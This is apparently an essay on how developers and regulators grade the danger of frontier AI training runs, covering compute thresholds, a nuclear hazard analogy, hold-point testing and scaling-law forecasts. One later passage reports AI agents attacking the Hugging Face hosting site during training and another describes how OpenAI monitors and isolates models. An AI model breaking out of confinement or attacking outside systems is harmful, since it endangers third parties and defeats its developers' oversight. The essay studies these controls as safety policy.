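On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from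 all developers. METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster.

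METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but called that figure very uncertain. If that estimate is right, a forecast based on planned compute alone would have missed most of the change. Effective compute would account for that change, but only after the developer had measured how much the new methods helped.

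The acceleration was also harder for outsiders to see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. The unreleased models make a steeper slope more likely. He notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This favours grading by developers, who can see their newest models, over grading by regulators who rely on published scores.

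But access to the data does not guarantee a correct grade. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, carried by Boston 25 News. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

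### Attacks that either work or fail

The main objection to this approach is that danger often depends on complete success, which an all-or-nothing score measures. A hacker who completes 19 of 20 necessary steps has not broken into the server, and a nearly correct recipe for a toxin may produce nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps in scores disappear by giving credit for partly correct answers, but the danger can still arrive suddenly when an attack has to work fully to harm anyone.

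Forecasters accept this but reply that a developer can forecast the chance of completing each step, which changes smoothly, and use it to calculate the success rate for the whole attack. If tests on earlier models suggest that the next one will complete each step with probability 0.95, and the attack has 20 steps, the expected success rate is 36%. The rate may have been 1% two generations earlier, but a developer who had tracked success on each step, and not only completed attacks, could have forecast the rise.

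However, the conversion magnifies errors. When errors are small, a 1% error in s becomes roughly a k% error in p. If the true reliability could be between 0.93 and 0.97, the chance of success on 20 steps could be between 23% and 54%. For 100 steps, the range is from less than 0.1% to about 5%. Forecasts are therefore least precise for long attacks, which may also be the most harmful.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. An attacker with a 12% chance of success per attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, if nobody notices the failures. A model that can detect and correct its own mistakes will also do better than s^k, the predicted success rate for a task of k steps that each succeed with probability s, because a wrong step no longer ruins the whole attempt. A developer who forecasts only the chance of success in one attempt with no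 mistakes may grade the run too low.

A developer also needs a measure that changes smoothly as capability grows. An addition problem has one correct answer, so a tester can measure the probability the model gives it. This doesn't work for hacking a server, which may have many weaknesses and so no single correct attack. The tester can instead divide a known attack into stages and measure success at each stage, or run thousands of attempts and look for rare successes. Both methods are practical in a simulated network, where a program can check the result. They are much harder in biology, where each trial may need people and laboratory work, and neither is possible for an attack that nobody has thought of.

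The precision needed in the conversion depends on where the boundary between grades lies. From a range of 23% to 54%, a developer cannot tell whether an attack will usually work. But if the strictest controls apply to any model that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts, the model gets the same grade at either end of the range.

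## The case for grading by an upper limit instead of a forecast

If a wide range of outcomes leads to the same grade, a developer may only need to know the worst that the run could produce, without forecasting the actual result. Engineers call this a bounding analysis. They assume the least favourable plausible value for each unknown quantity, which gives a limit that the real outcome should not exceed. For example, a warehouse owner can't predict how a fire would start or spread, but if the warehouse holds 100 litres of solvent, no more than 100 litres of solvent can burn.

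With an upper limit, an AI developer would grade a run by the most dangerous model that its planned inputs could produce. Arguments about emergence would then matter much less, because the developer would already have assumed a sudden jump in capability when setting the grade.

### How the US grades its nuclear facilities

The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (DOE-STD-1027, 2018) sets out a bounding method in daily use. The contractor running a facility places it in one of four categories, mainly by how much radioactive material it holds.

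| Category | Harm the facility could cause | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Significant harm off the site | A reactor of 20 megawatts or more |
| 2 | Significant harm across the site | Enough material to give a person just under 300 metres away a dose of 1 rem, or enough for an accidental chain reaction |
| 3 | Significant harm close by | Enough material to give a person 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem |
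| Below 3 | Less than this | Smaller amounts |

The department has converted these doses into a threshold for each radioactive substance, measured in curies, a unit of radioactivity. For caesium-137, a product of nuclear fission, category 3 starts at 61.9 curies (about 0.7 grams) and category 2 at 20,800 curies (239 grams). Where a facility holds several substances, the contractor divides the amount of each by its threshold and adds up the results:

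S = Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + …

Q is the amount of a substance and T its threshold. If S is 1 or more, the facility belongs in that category. Take a hypothetical facility that never holds more than 40 curies of caesium-137 and 150 curies of cobalt-60:

| Substance | Most ever held | Fraction of category 3 threshold | Fraction of category 2 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 40 curies | 40 / 61.9 = 0.65 | 40 / 20,800 = 0.0019 |
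| Cobalt-60 | 150 curies | 150 / 290 = 0.52 | 150 / 258,000 = 0.0006 |
| Sum | | 1.16 | 0.0025 |

The facility is in category 3, although neither substance would put it there alone. Assigning the category did not require predicting an accident. The contractor also has to base the category on the largest amount the facility will ever hold, so usually holding less does not lower it.

A contractor can argue for a different category after a fuller analysis, but only on limited grounds. For example, the threshold for phosphorus-32 is about 12 curies, assuming that half of the material could escape into the air. If the facility holds it in a form from which only 1% could escape, the threshold rises fiftyfold, to 600 curies. The contractor gets no credit for filters, alarms or careful staff, because the analysis must assume there are no safeguards. The contractor also can't dismiss a physically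 possible operating accident just because it is very unlikely. However, the contractor may exclude from the count sealed capsules and certain shipping containers that meet set standards.

The standard also covers a hazard that does appear suddenly. Radiation dose rises in proportion to the amount released, but fissile material such as plutonium can start a chain reaction once there is enough of it in one place. A facility that holds more than a set mass therefore goes straight to category 2, unless the contractor can show that a chain reaction is impossible. Physicists know those masses, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for a dangerous capability in a language model.

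### Grading a run by its compute

Compute is the obvious counterpart to the nuclear inventory, because a developer has to reserve it before a large run begins. Legislators in Europe and California have used it.

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has them once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission expects providers to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts, so a provider may have to notify it before there is any model to test.

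Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. But the Act covers models that a provider places on the EU market, so it may not apply to a model that the company only uses internally.

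California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning and RL in the total. It covers anyone who has trained such a model or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute. A company therefore becomes a "frontier developer" at the start of a run. Most of its duties come later or apply to the company as a whole:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.
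- Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

At Berkeley Lab, a higher level brings specified controls and a more senior approver. Under either law, by contrast, a developer above the threshold can start training without anyone's permission and chooses most of the controls itself.

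The EU threshold is also only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The nuclear procedure is similar, in that a quick count comes first and a fuller analysis may change the result. But a nuclear contractor argues from the physical form of the material. An AI provider has to argue about what the model can do, which before training requires the forecast that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

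Companies may end up with two grades for the same run. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit the California and EU rules. It describes its older *Preparedness Framework*, which remains the basis of its own approach to severe risks, as independent of the legal compute thresholds.

### Why compute is a leaky limit

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so compute doesn't set an upper limit on capability in the way that the amount of hazardous material in a building limits the dose it can give anyone.

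Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated how quickly this happens from results published between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. EU negotiators agreed on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023. If progress had continued at the same pace, this is how far the threshold would have slipped by December 2026:

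| Halving time | Gain in one year | Gain in three years | Compute now needed to match 10²⁵ operations in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 147 times | 6.8 × 10²² |

These figures are rough, since the data end in 2023 and predicting text is not the same as hacking or doing biology. The recent pace may well be faster. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity says gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The researcher was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to compare models by their loss.

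A grade based on pretraining can also miss capability added in post-training. The loss figures that OpenAI released with the proposal differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between the two models and measured the loss on a small amount of text. If he is right, grading those models by their pretraining would have missed most of the improvement. The EU and California thresholds do better because they also count compute spent on RL, but they can't count the tools and prompting methods that people add after training, or the extra time a finished model may spend reasoning about a problem.

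The Department of Energy's nuclear standard also weights each substance by how dangerous it is. The category 3 threshold is 0.146 curies for iodine-129 and 784 million curies for argon-37. A compute threshold counts every operation equally, whether the model is learning poetry or virology. Effective compute could provide only some of the missing weights, because its multiplier differs from one skill to another.

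Legislators could lower the limit every year to keep ahead of progress, but it would then cover a great many harmless models and still miss the capabilities that tools and prompting add. To be sure of staying ahead, they would have to assume something like the five-month halving time, which would put the limit at about 7 × 10²² operations today, less than a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3.

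An upper limit is easier to defend for a run that is well behind the frontier. If a developer has already trained and thoroughly tested a larger model with the same methods and similar data, and found no dangerous skill in biology, a smaller model trained the same way is unlikely to have one. The developer can then use the larger model's grade as an upper limit for the smaller one. This works only if the tests of the larger model were good and nothing important has changed, and it doesn't help with a run that is larger than any before it.

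### When every large run gets the top grade

A limit loose enough to be safe may put every frontier run in the same grade. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 had already used almost four times the EU AI Act's compute threshold. The Act's compute test puts it in the same class as any later model trained with a hundred times as much compute, so a company or regulator can't use the grade to decide which of the two needs more attention.

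Defenders of the method reply that the top grade is correct for a run nobody can forecast. Let p be the chance that a run produces a dangerous capability, L the harm that the extra controls would prevent if it did, and C the cost of those controls. The top grade is worth its cost when

p × L > C

If the top grade would prevent harm 10,000 times as large as its cost, it is justified whenever the probability of that harm exceeds 0.01%. A developer who admits having no reliable forecast can hardly claim to know that the probability is lower.

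OpenAI has moved towards grading by an upper limit. By December 2025 it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). In August 2026 it applied its strictest controls to training and testing of its Astra models because they might reach a critical level of hacking ability (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier RL run, whatever the model's likely capabilities.

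The nuclear standard supports part of the defence, because its category is meant to determine whether a facility needs a formal safety analysis, not to choose the controls. Contractors then match the method of analysis to the work, from a round of "what if" questions for simple operations to far more elaborate studies for chemical processing. A top grade for every frontier run could likewise require each developer to carry out a detailed analysis before the run starts. That analysis would be harder than one for a nuclear facility, where the analyst knows what is in the building. OpenAI accepts that safety arguments for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

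The burden of the controls also matters more than the simple formula allows for. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI tightened its rules in August, a significant number of projects had to wait for the company to upgrade the systems they ran on. The company moved safety and alignment work first. It needed a way to rank the projects, and giving them all the same grade doesn't provide one. Developers may also lose interest in collecting evidence about a run if no evidence could lower its grade. The Department of Energy avoids that problem by allowing a lower category when a contractor can justify it, but the department must approve any move below category 3.

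### A default that needs no forecast

Training the model without a live internet connection is a control that suits any top-grade run. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI announced in October 2026, after a series of incidents, that it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training. OpenAI repeated this the following month in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the company also uses several layers of isolation, because it concluded from its agents' attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July that a single barrier is not enough.

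A developer only has to know that a run is a frontier run to apply this rule. The rule limits what a model can reach, which reduces the harm from both unforeseen skills and an unforeseen tendency to misuse skills. The drawback is that a model meant to learn to use live websites has to practise on copies or simulations.

Isolation is still no reason to lower the grade. The Department of Energy gives no credit for safeguards because they can fail, and that reasoning is stronger for AI. A model that is better at hacking is more likely to get past the software that confines it, whereas a filter in a nuclear facility is no more likely to fail with caesium behind it than with cobalt.

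The default also applies only to training. IT之家 reports that once a model is in use inside OpenAI, staff can give it wider access to the internet, internal messages and code, and the company then relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring. The developer has to decide again before widening access, and by then it has a model to test.

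## The case for testing at hold points during the run

Every checkpoint is a working model, so a developer can start testing long before training ends. People who favour hold points conclude that the developer only needs to know, at each one, that the next stage of training is safe, and doesn't need to know in advance how dangerous the finished model will be.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out an early version of this plan. Before a frontier run, the developer tests weaker models, including experimental ones built in preparation, and tries to forecast how the planned model will do. During the run, researchers test for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, which can correct a bad forecast. The developer has reason to delay the run if the weaker models give worrying results, and to pause it if a checkpoint does.

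### If-then commitments

A test only protects anyone if the developer has decided beforehand what to do about the result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. In an if-then commitment, the developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready.

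Karnofsky's main example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could release such a model only in ways that reliably stopped even a determined user from getting that advice. It could store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the parameters needed to run it.

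People who expect the capability next year and people who think it is decades away can both support such a commitment, because it places no burden on models that lack the capability.

The storage condition also requires the developer to act early, because a checkpoint is worth stealing as soon as it has the capability. Karnofsky therefore expects that a developer without the safeguards would have to pause at the first warning signs.

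Testing at hold points requires two levels of the same capability. Stronger safeguards must already be working when a model reaches the danger level. The warning level is lower, and reaching it triggers action while there is still time to put those safeguards in place. The buffer is the factor by which effective compute can grow between the two levels.

### One cycle

A cycle has four steps:

1. The developer trains the model up to the hold point.
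2. Testers measure the dangerous capability, using the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the most the checkpoint can do.
3. They compare the result with the warning level.
4. The developer continues, adds safeguards or stops.

Anthropic (2023) worked out the last step in detail in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk:

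| Test result | Response |
|---|---|
| Below the warning level | Continue to the next test |
| At the warning level, stronger safeguards ready | Activate the safeguards, then continue |
| At the warning level, safeguards not ready | Pause and study how dangerous the model really is |
| Study finds the test was too cautious | Write new tests and update the policy, then continue |
| Study finds the model is close to the danger level | Stay paused until the safeguards are working |
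| Model has already passed the danger level | Lock down the weights at once and decide whether to delete them |

During a pause, the developer can wait for better security, but Shevlane and colleagues also suggest finding out why the capability appeared, changing the data or training tasks, or settling for a smaller model. They warn that a change should address the cause, not just lower the score on the available tests. They add that in a mature system, an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky run before it went ahead.

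Pauses are expensive, so a developer has to plan for them. Shevlane and colleagues recommend having other projects ready to run on the idle computers, and not promising customers or investors a release date. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to stop.

Anthropic also expected thorough tests to be slow, because testers would probably have to fine-tune each checkpoint first. To save time, it allowed testers to start with a simple multiple-choice test and run the longer tests only if the model did well.

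### How large the buffer has to be

Suppose the model reaches the warning level at effective compute W and the danger level at D. The buffer B is D/W. The developer tests each time effective compute grows by a factor of g.

The worst case is a test just before the model reaches W. The model passes, and the next test comes at almost g × W. If training continues while the testers work, effective compute grows by a further factor r before the result arrives. The developer then learns about the problem at about g × r × W, and this has to be below D. The condition is therefore

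g × r < B

If the run stops at each hold point, r is 1 and the buffer only has to be larger than the interval between tests. Anthropic chose to test at every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could safely continue during the tests. With those figures, r can be at most 1.5. If a run uses compute at a steady rate and its methods don't change, the results of a test on day 30 would have to arrive by day 45.

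A drug trial in London in 2006 shows what can happen when people take the next step before seeing the result of the last one. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that nobody had given to humans. Staff started with a dose about 500 times smaller than one that had appeared safe in animals, and gave it to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. The first symptoms took roughly an hour to appear, by which time most of the men had received the drug. All six became critically ill but survived. An expert group appointed by the British government later recommended observing each volunteer for a suitable period before dosing the next.

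The small starting dose didn't help because the animal tests had poorly predicted the human reaction. The gap between volunteers could have limited the harm, but ten minutes was too short for staff to learn anything from the first man. A developer who keeps training while testers work takes a similar risk unless the buffer covers the training done before the results arrive.

### A worked example

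In a hypothetical hacking task, a model must get all 20 steps right. Its chance of an error at each step is 0.2 · C^(−0.3), where C is effective compute as a multiple of the amount used for the last model that the developer tested thoroughly. Its success rate on the whole task is therefore (1 − 0.2 · C^(−0.3))^20. The developer sets the warning level at 5% success and the danger level at 30%, and tests each time effective compute quadruples.

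| Effective compute | Error per step | Success on the whole task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | Continue |
| 4 | 13% | 6% | Above the warning level |
| 16 | 9% | 16% | Above the warning level |
| 64 | 6% | 31% | Above the danger level |

The success rate passes 5% at about 3.4 units of effective compute and 30% at about 60, so the buffer is a factor of roughly 18. The test at 4 units gives the warning, and effective compute could still grow fifteenfold before the model became dangerous. The schedule would work even with the worst timing, in which one test came just before 3.4 units, because the next would come at about 13, well short of 60.

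Now suppose the ability forms quickly, as in-context learning did. The success rate stays close to zero until 5 units, where it passes the warning level. It passes the danger level at 15, so the buffer is only a factor of 3. The test at 4 units finds nothing, and the test at 16 finds a model that is already dangerous. Between 15 and 16 units, the developer trains and stores a dangerous model under controls meant for a safe one.

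Whether the schedule misses the ability depends partly on luck. If the rise had run from 3 to 9 units, the test at 4 would have caught it. When the buffer is smaller than the interval, and the rise is equally likely to start at any point on a logarithmic scale, the chance that no test falls inside it is

1 − log B / log g

This gives the following chances of a miss when training stops during each test:

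| Buffer | Tests every 2× | Tests every 4× | Tests every 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| 3× | 0% | 21% | 39% |
| 6× | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Continuing to train during the tests makes a late warning more likely. With a threefold buffer and tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, the chance of a late warning rises from 21% to 50% if effective compute grows by half during the tests.

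Testing at every doubling closes most of these gaps, but it requires six tests instead of three to get from 1 unit to 64. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* argues that finding out what a model can do is starting to take significant time and compute. The burden of a schedule therefore depends on how long each test takes as well as the number of tests.

A schedule based on multiples also leaves long stretches of training without a test. In the example, three quarters of the compute is used between 16 and 64 units. If a new model will use only three times the effective compute of the last one tested, a fourfold rule requires no test during the run unless another trigger applies.

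### The early schedules

The first company policies set numerical intervals between tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Google DeepMind as saying in 2024 that it was "aiming to" test at every sixfold increase. Another post there, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, gives the intended buffer as at least sixfold.

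| Policy | Growth in effective compute between tests | Other triggers | Buffer | Growth allowed while awaiting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4× | Every three months | 6× | 1.5× |
| OpenAI, 2023 draft | 2× | Major algorithmic breakthrough | Not stated | Cannot be calculated |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6× | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | At least 6× | None if the buffer is exactly 6× |

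SaferAI preferred OpenAI's schedule to Anthropic's because of the interval between tests. But under the condition g × r < B, the interval alone doesn't determine which schedule is safer. Testing at every doubling with a buffer of 1.5 could miss a dangerous model, while testing at every fourfold increase with a true buffer of 6 would not, provided the results came back quickly enough.

The word "true" matters because a company has to estimate its buffer, even though it can choose its interval. Testers measure success rates and have to convert the gap between two of them into a multiple of compute. In the worked example, doubling the exponent from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the buffer to its square root, from 18 to about 4.2. The tests and the warning and danger levels would be the same, but the fourfold schedule would have almost no margin left. Anthropic acknowledged that higher levels of risk might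 need a larger buffer or tests at every doubling.

The three-month triggers covered improvements that don't depend on a large new run, such as better fine-tuning and tools. These improvements have become more important since 2023. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and gives this as a reason for tests the company can run more often.

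### What companies and the EU require now

Later policies rely less on fixed multiples of compute. Of the 12 company policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine addressed when to test and eight included conditions for halting development. The triggers varied:

- Anthropic, in the version then in force, required a comprehensive assessment when a model was at least four times ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risky subjects, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods.
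- Google DeepMind gave the end of a pretraining or post-training run as an example of when it might test.
- Microsoft ran a first round of tests during pretraining, after pretraining and before deployment, and repeated it at least every six months.
- Naver, a South Korean technology company, aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold.

A test at the end of pretraining comes at a natural break, when the developer can still add controls before the model gets tools in RL. But it comes too late to warn of a capability that formed earlier in pretraining, and by then the developer has already been storing a model with that capability.

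The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, ties testing mainly to deployment. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. METR quotes a further rule that OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI picks a checkpoint to assess during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the unfinished model could pose a severe risk. A forecast that is too low could therefore prevent the test that would have exposed the mistake.

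Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, moves further towards regular reporting by requiring a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover publicly deployed models and any internally deployed model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. If the company decides between reports that it has such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The rules for these reports set no interval in compute. Publication lets outsiders check the company's reasoning, but a report that can appear after the model is in use doesn't work as a hold point for the run that produced the model.

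The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring hold points. The Code is voluntary, since companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies that sign it agree to:

- define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not yet reached;
- run lighter tests at suitable trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or other measures;
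- carry out a full risk assessment at least before putting the model on the EU market;
- continue development only if the risks are acceptable, and take measures first if the risks will foreseeably soon stop being so.

The last item includes a buffer, because the company has to act before the risk becomes unacceptable. CSET notes that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but have to define it beforehand, which stops them from relaxing it when a release is due.

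Inference Magazine quotes what appears to be an earlier draft of the Code, which suggested tests at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, at milestones the company had documented before training. The final measure on trigger points leaves the spacing to the company, so a company could follow the Code whether or not its schedule satisfies g × r < B.

Developers can also put a hold point before the run. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests to see how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This is close to the first half of the plan that Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023.

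### Shorter forecasts

A developer who tests at hold points must still predict whether the next stage of training will be safe, because the model it will produce doesn't exist yet. The developer can support that prediction with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is safe enough. The advantage of hold points is that each prediction covers only the next stage instead of the whole run.

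Suppose the developer in the worked example has tested the model at 1 unit but doesn't know the exponent, which could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. The forecasts are then:

| Forecast for | Success if the exponent is 0.2 | Success if the exponent is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 4% | 9% |
| 64 units | 16% | 46% |

The forecast for 64 units is useless for deciding whether the finished model will pass the danger level of 30%. Both ends of the forecast for 4 units are well below that level, so the developer can train that far with the present controls. The test at 4 units then gives a second measurement, which narrows the range before the next decision. The method still assumes that the ability keeps improving along a curve of roughly this shape, which it did not do in the case of the threefold rise.

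The developer also needs a grade for the first stage, because some controls have to be in place when training starts. During pretraining, the developer can use the grade of a similar, well-tested earlier model until the new model becomes as capable. After that, the developer can assign a new grade at each hold point for the next stage. Each stage is then graded before it starts, even though the whole run is not graded in advance.

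### Safeguards that take time and harm between tests

A warning is of limited use if the safeguards take much longer to build than the next stage takes to train. In its 2023 draft, OpenAI planned to forecast risks because safeguards such as stronger security take time to put in place. In one of the draft's hypothetical cases, a new prompting technique leads staff to expect that a model will reach a Critical level of hacking ability within six months. Under the draft's rules, the company would then stop training that model until it had sufficient safeguards, without waiting for a test to confirm the danger.

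A developer with no long-range forecast can stay safe by pausing the run at the warning level until the safeguards are ready. But if the run sits idle for a year, the developer will be under great pressure to decide that the warning was a false alarm. With a rough forecast made before the run, the developer can start the security work early, even if the forecast is too uncertain to justify any particular grade.

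A hold point also can't prevent harm between tests. During RL, a model with tools could break into another computer an hour after passing a test. The buffer condition doesn't help, because it concerns how fast a capability grows, and a model can use a capability it already has at any moment.

OpenAI's approach in August 2026 was to monitor RL runs and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute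 of the work it covers.

Thirty minutes is far shorter than any interval between capability tests, but it may still be too long to stop a fast attack. To limit the damage in the meantime, the developer has to set up isolation before the first task begins.

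## How well small runs have predicted large ones

Grading a whole run and making a decision at a hold point both depend on a forecast. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 and Meta's for Llama 3 show that forecasts can succeed, but the companies chose to publish these successes, so they are weak evidence of how often forecasts fail. Since 2024, researchers have tested forecasts of task performance more systematically by fitting a curve to the scores of small models, using it to predict the scores of larger ones, and measuring the error.

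### Why two studies of the same question disagree

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). The earlier paper reported a law linking loss to a model's average score across many tasks, and left individual tasks for later work. Lourie and colleagues checked whether each task's scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped late, or were too noisy or flat to show a usable trend.

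Five months later, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski and colleagues at Apple, reported accurate forecasts on all 12 of the benchmarks it covered. The researchers trained one series of models, with up to 17 billion parameters, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and a second series on general web text. They skipped the loss and related scores directly to compute:

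−log Q = A · C^(−α)

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The formula is nearly the same as OpenAI's for GPT-4, but it uses the logarithm of the average score instead of the average of the scores' logarithms.

The law was fitted to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, and it predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science exam questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

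The two results are compatible, because the studies differ in almost every choice that matters:

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46, from an earlier study | 12 popular benchmarks |
| Predictor | Loss on a chosen sample of text | Training compute |
| Training data and setup | Several | Fixed within each series |
| Scores close to guessing | Included | Left out of the fit |
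| Test | Does a line fit the known scores? | How far off is the forecast for larger runs? |

The treatment of low scores probably explains much of the gap. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the Apple formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. That removes the flat stretch before a jump, which is what makes a task look emergent. Lourie and colleagues also counted an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but the Apple formula can produce one. Some tasks that failed the Lourie test might therefore have passed the Krajewski test.

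A method that fits the small runs better can also predict the large ones worse. This happened on ARC Challenge with the two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then score from loss, when it was compared with one of the curves that predict score directly from compute. Across the benchmarks in that comparison, the two-step method's average error was about three times that of the direct law. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first step that the second step magnifies. A developer can't tell from the fit alone which method to trust, and has to leave some larger runs out of the fit to test the predictions.

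Whether small runs predict large ones can depend as much on the experimental setup as on the task. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three of them followed different trends in the two groups' experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups' setups differed in the number of answer options, among other things. On the reading test BoolQ, one group's scores seemed to have no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some apparent failures of prediction therefore come from the limited range of the experiments.

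A developer who uses the same recipe for small and large runs is in the same, more favourable position as the Apple researchers. Frontier developers rarely do this, because they are also trying to improve the recipe. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on general web text, their models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. A forecast from those runs would have been useless for a larger run that added programming data. This matters for safety because new data could add a dangerous skill that the smaller models had no opportunity to learn.

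### Small runs that were badly tuned

Small runs can also mislead when their developers have not found good hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). *Small-Scale Experiments* tested how much these settings matter by fitting a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checking its prediction for a model with 268 million.

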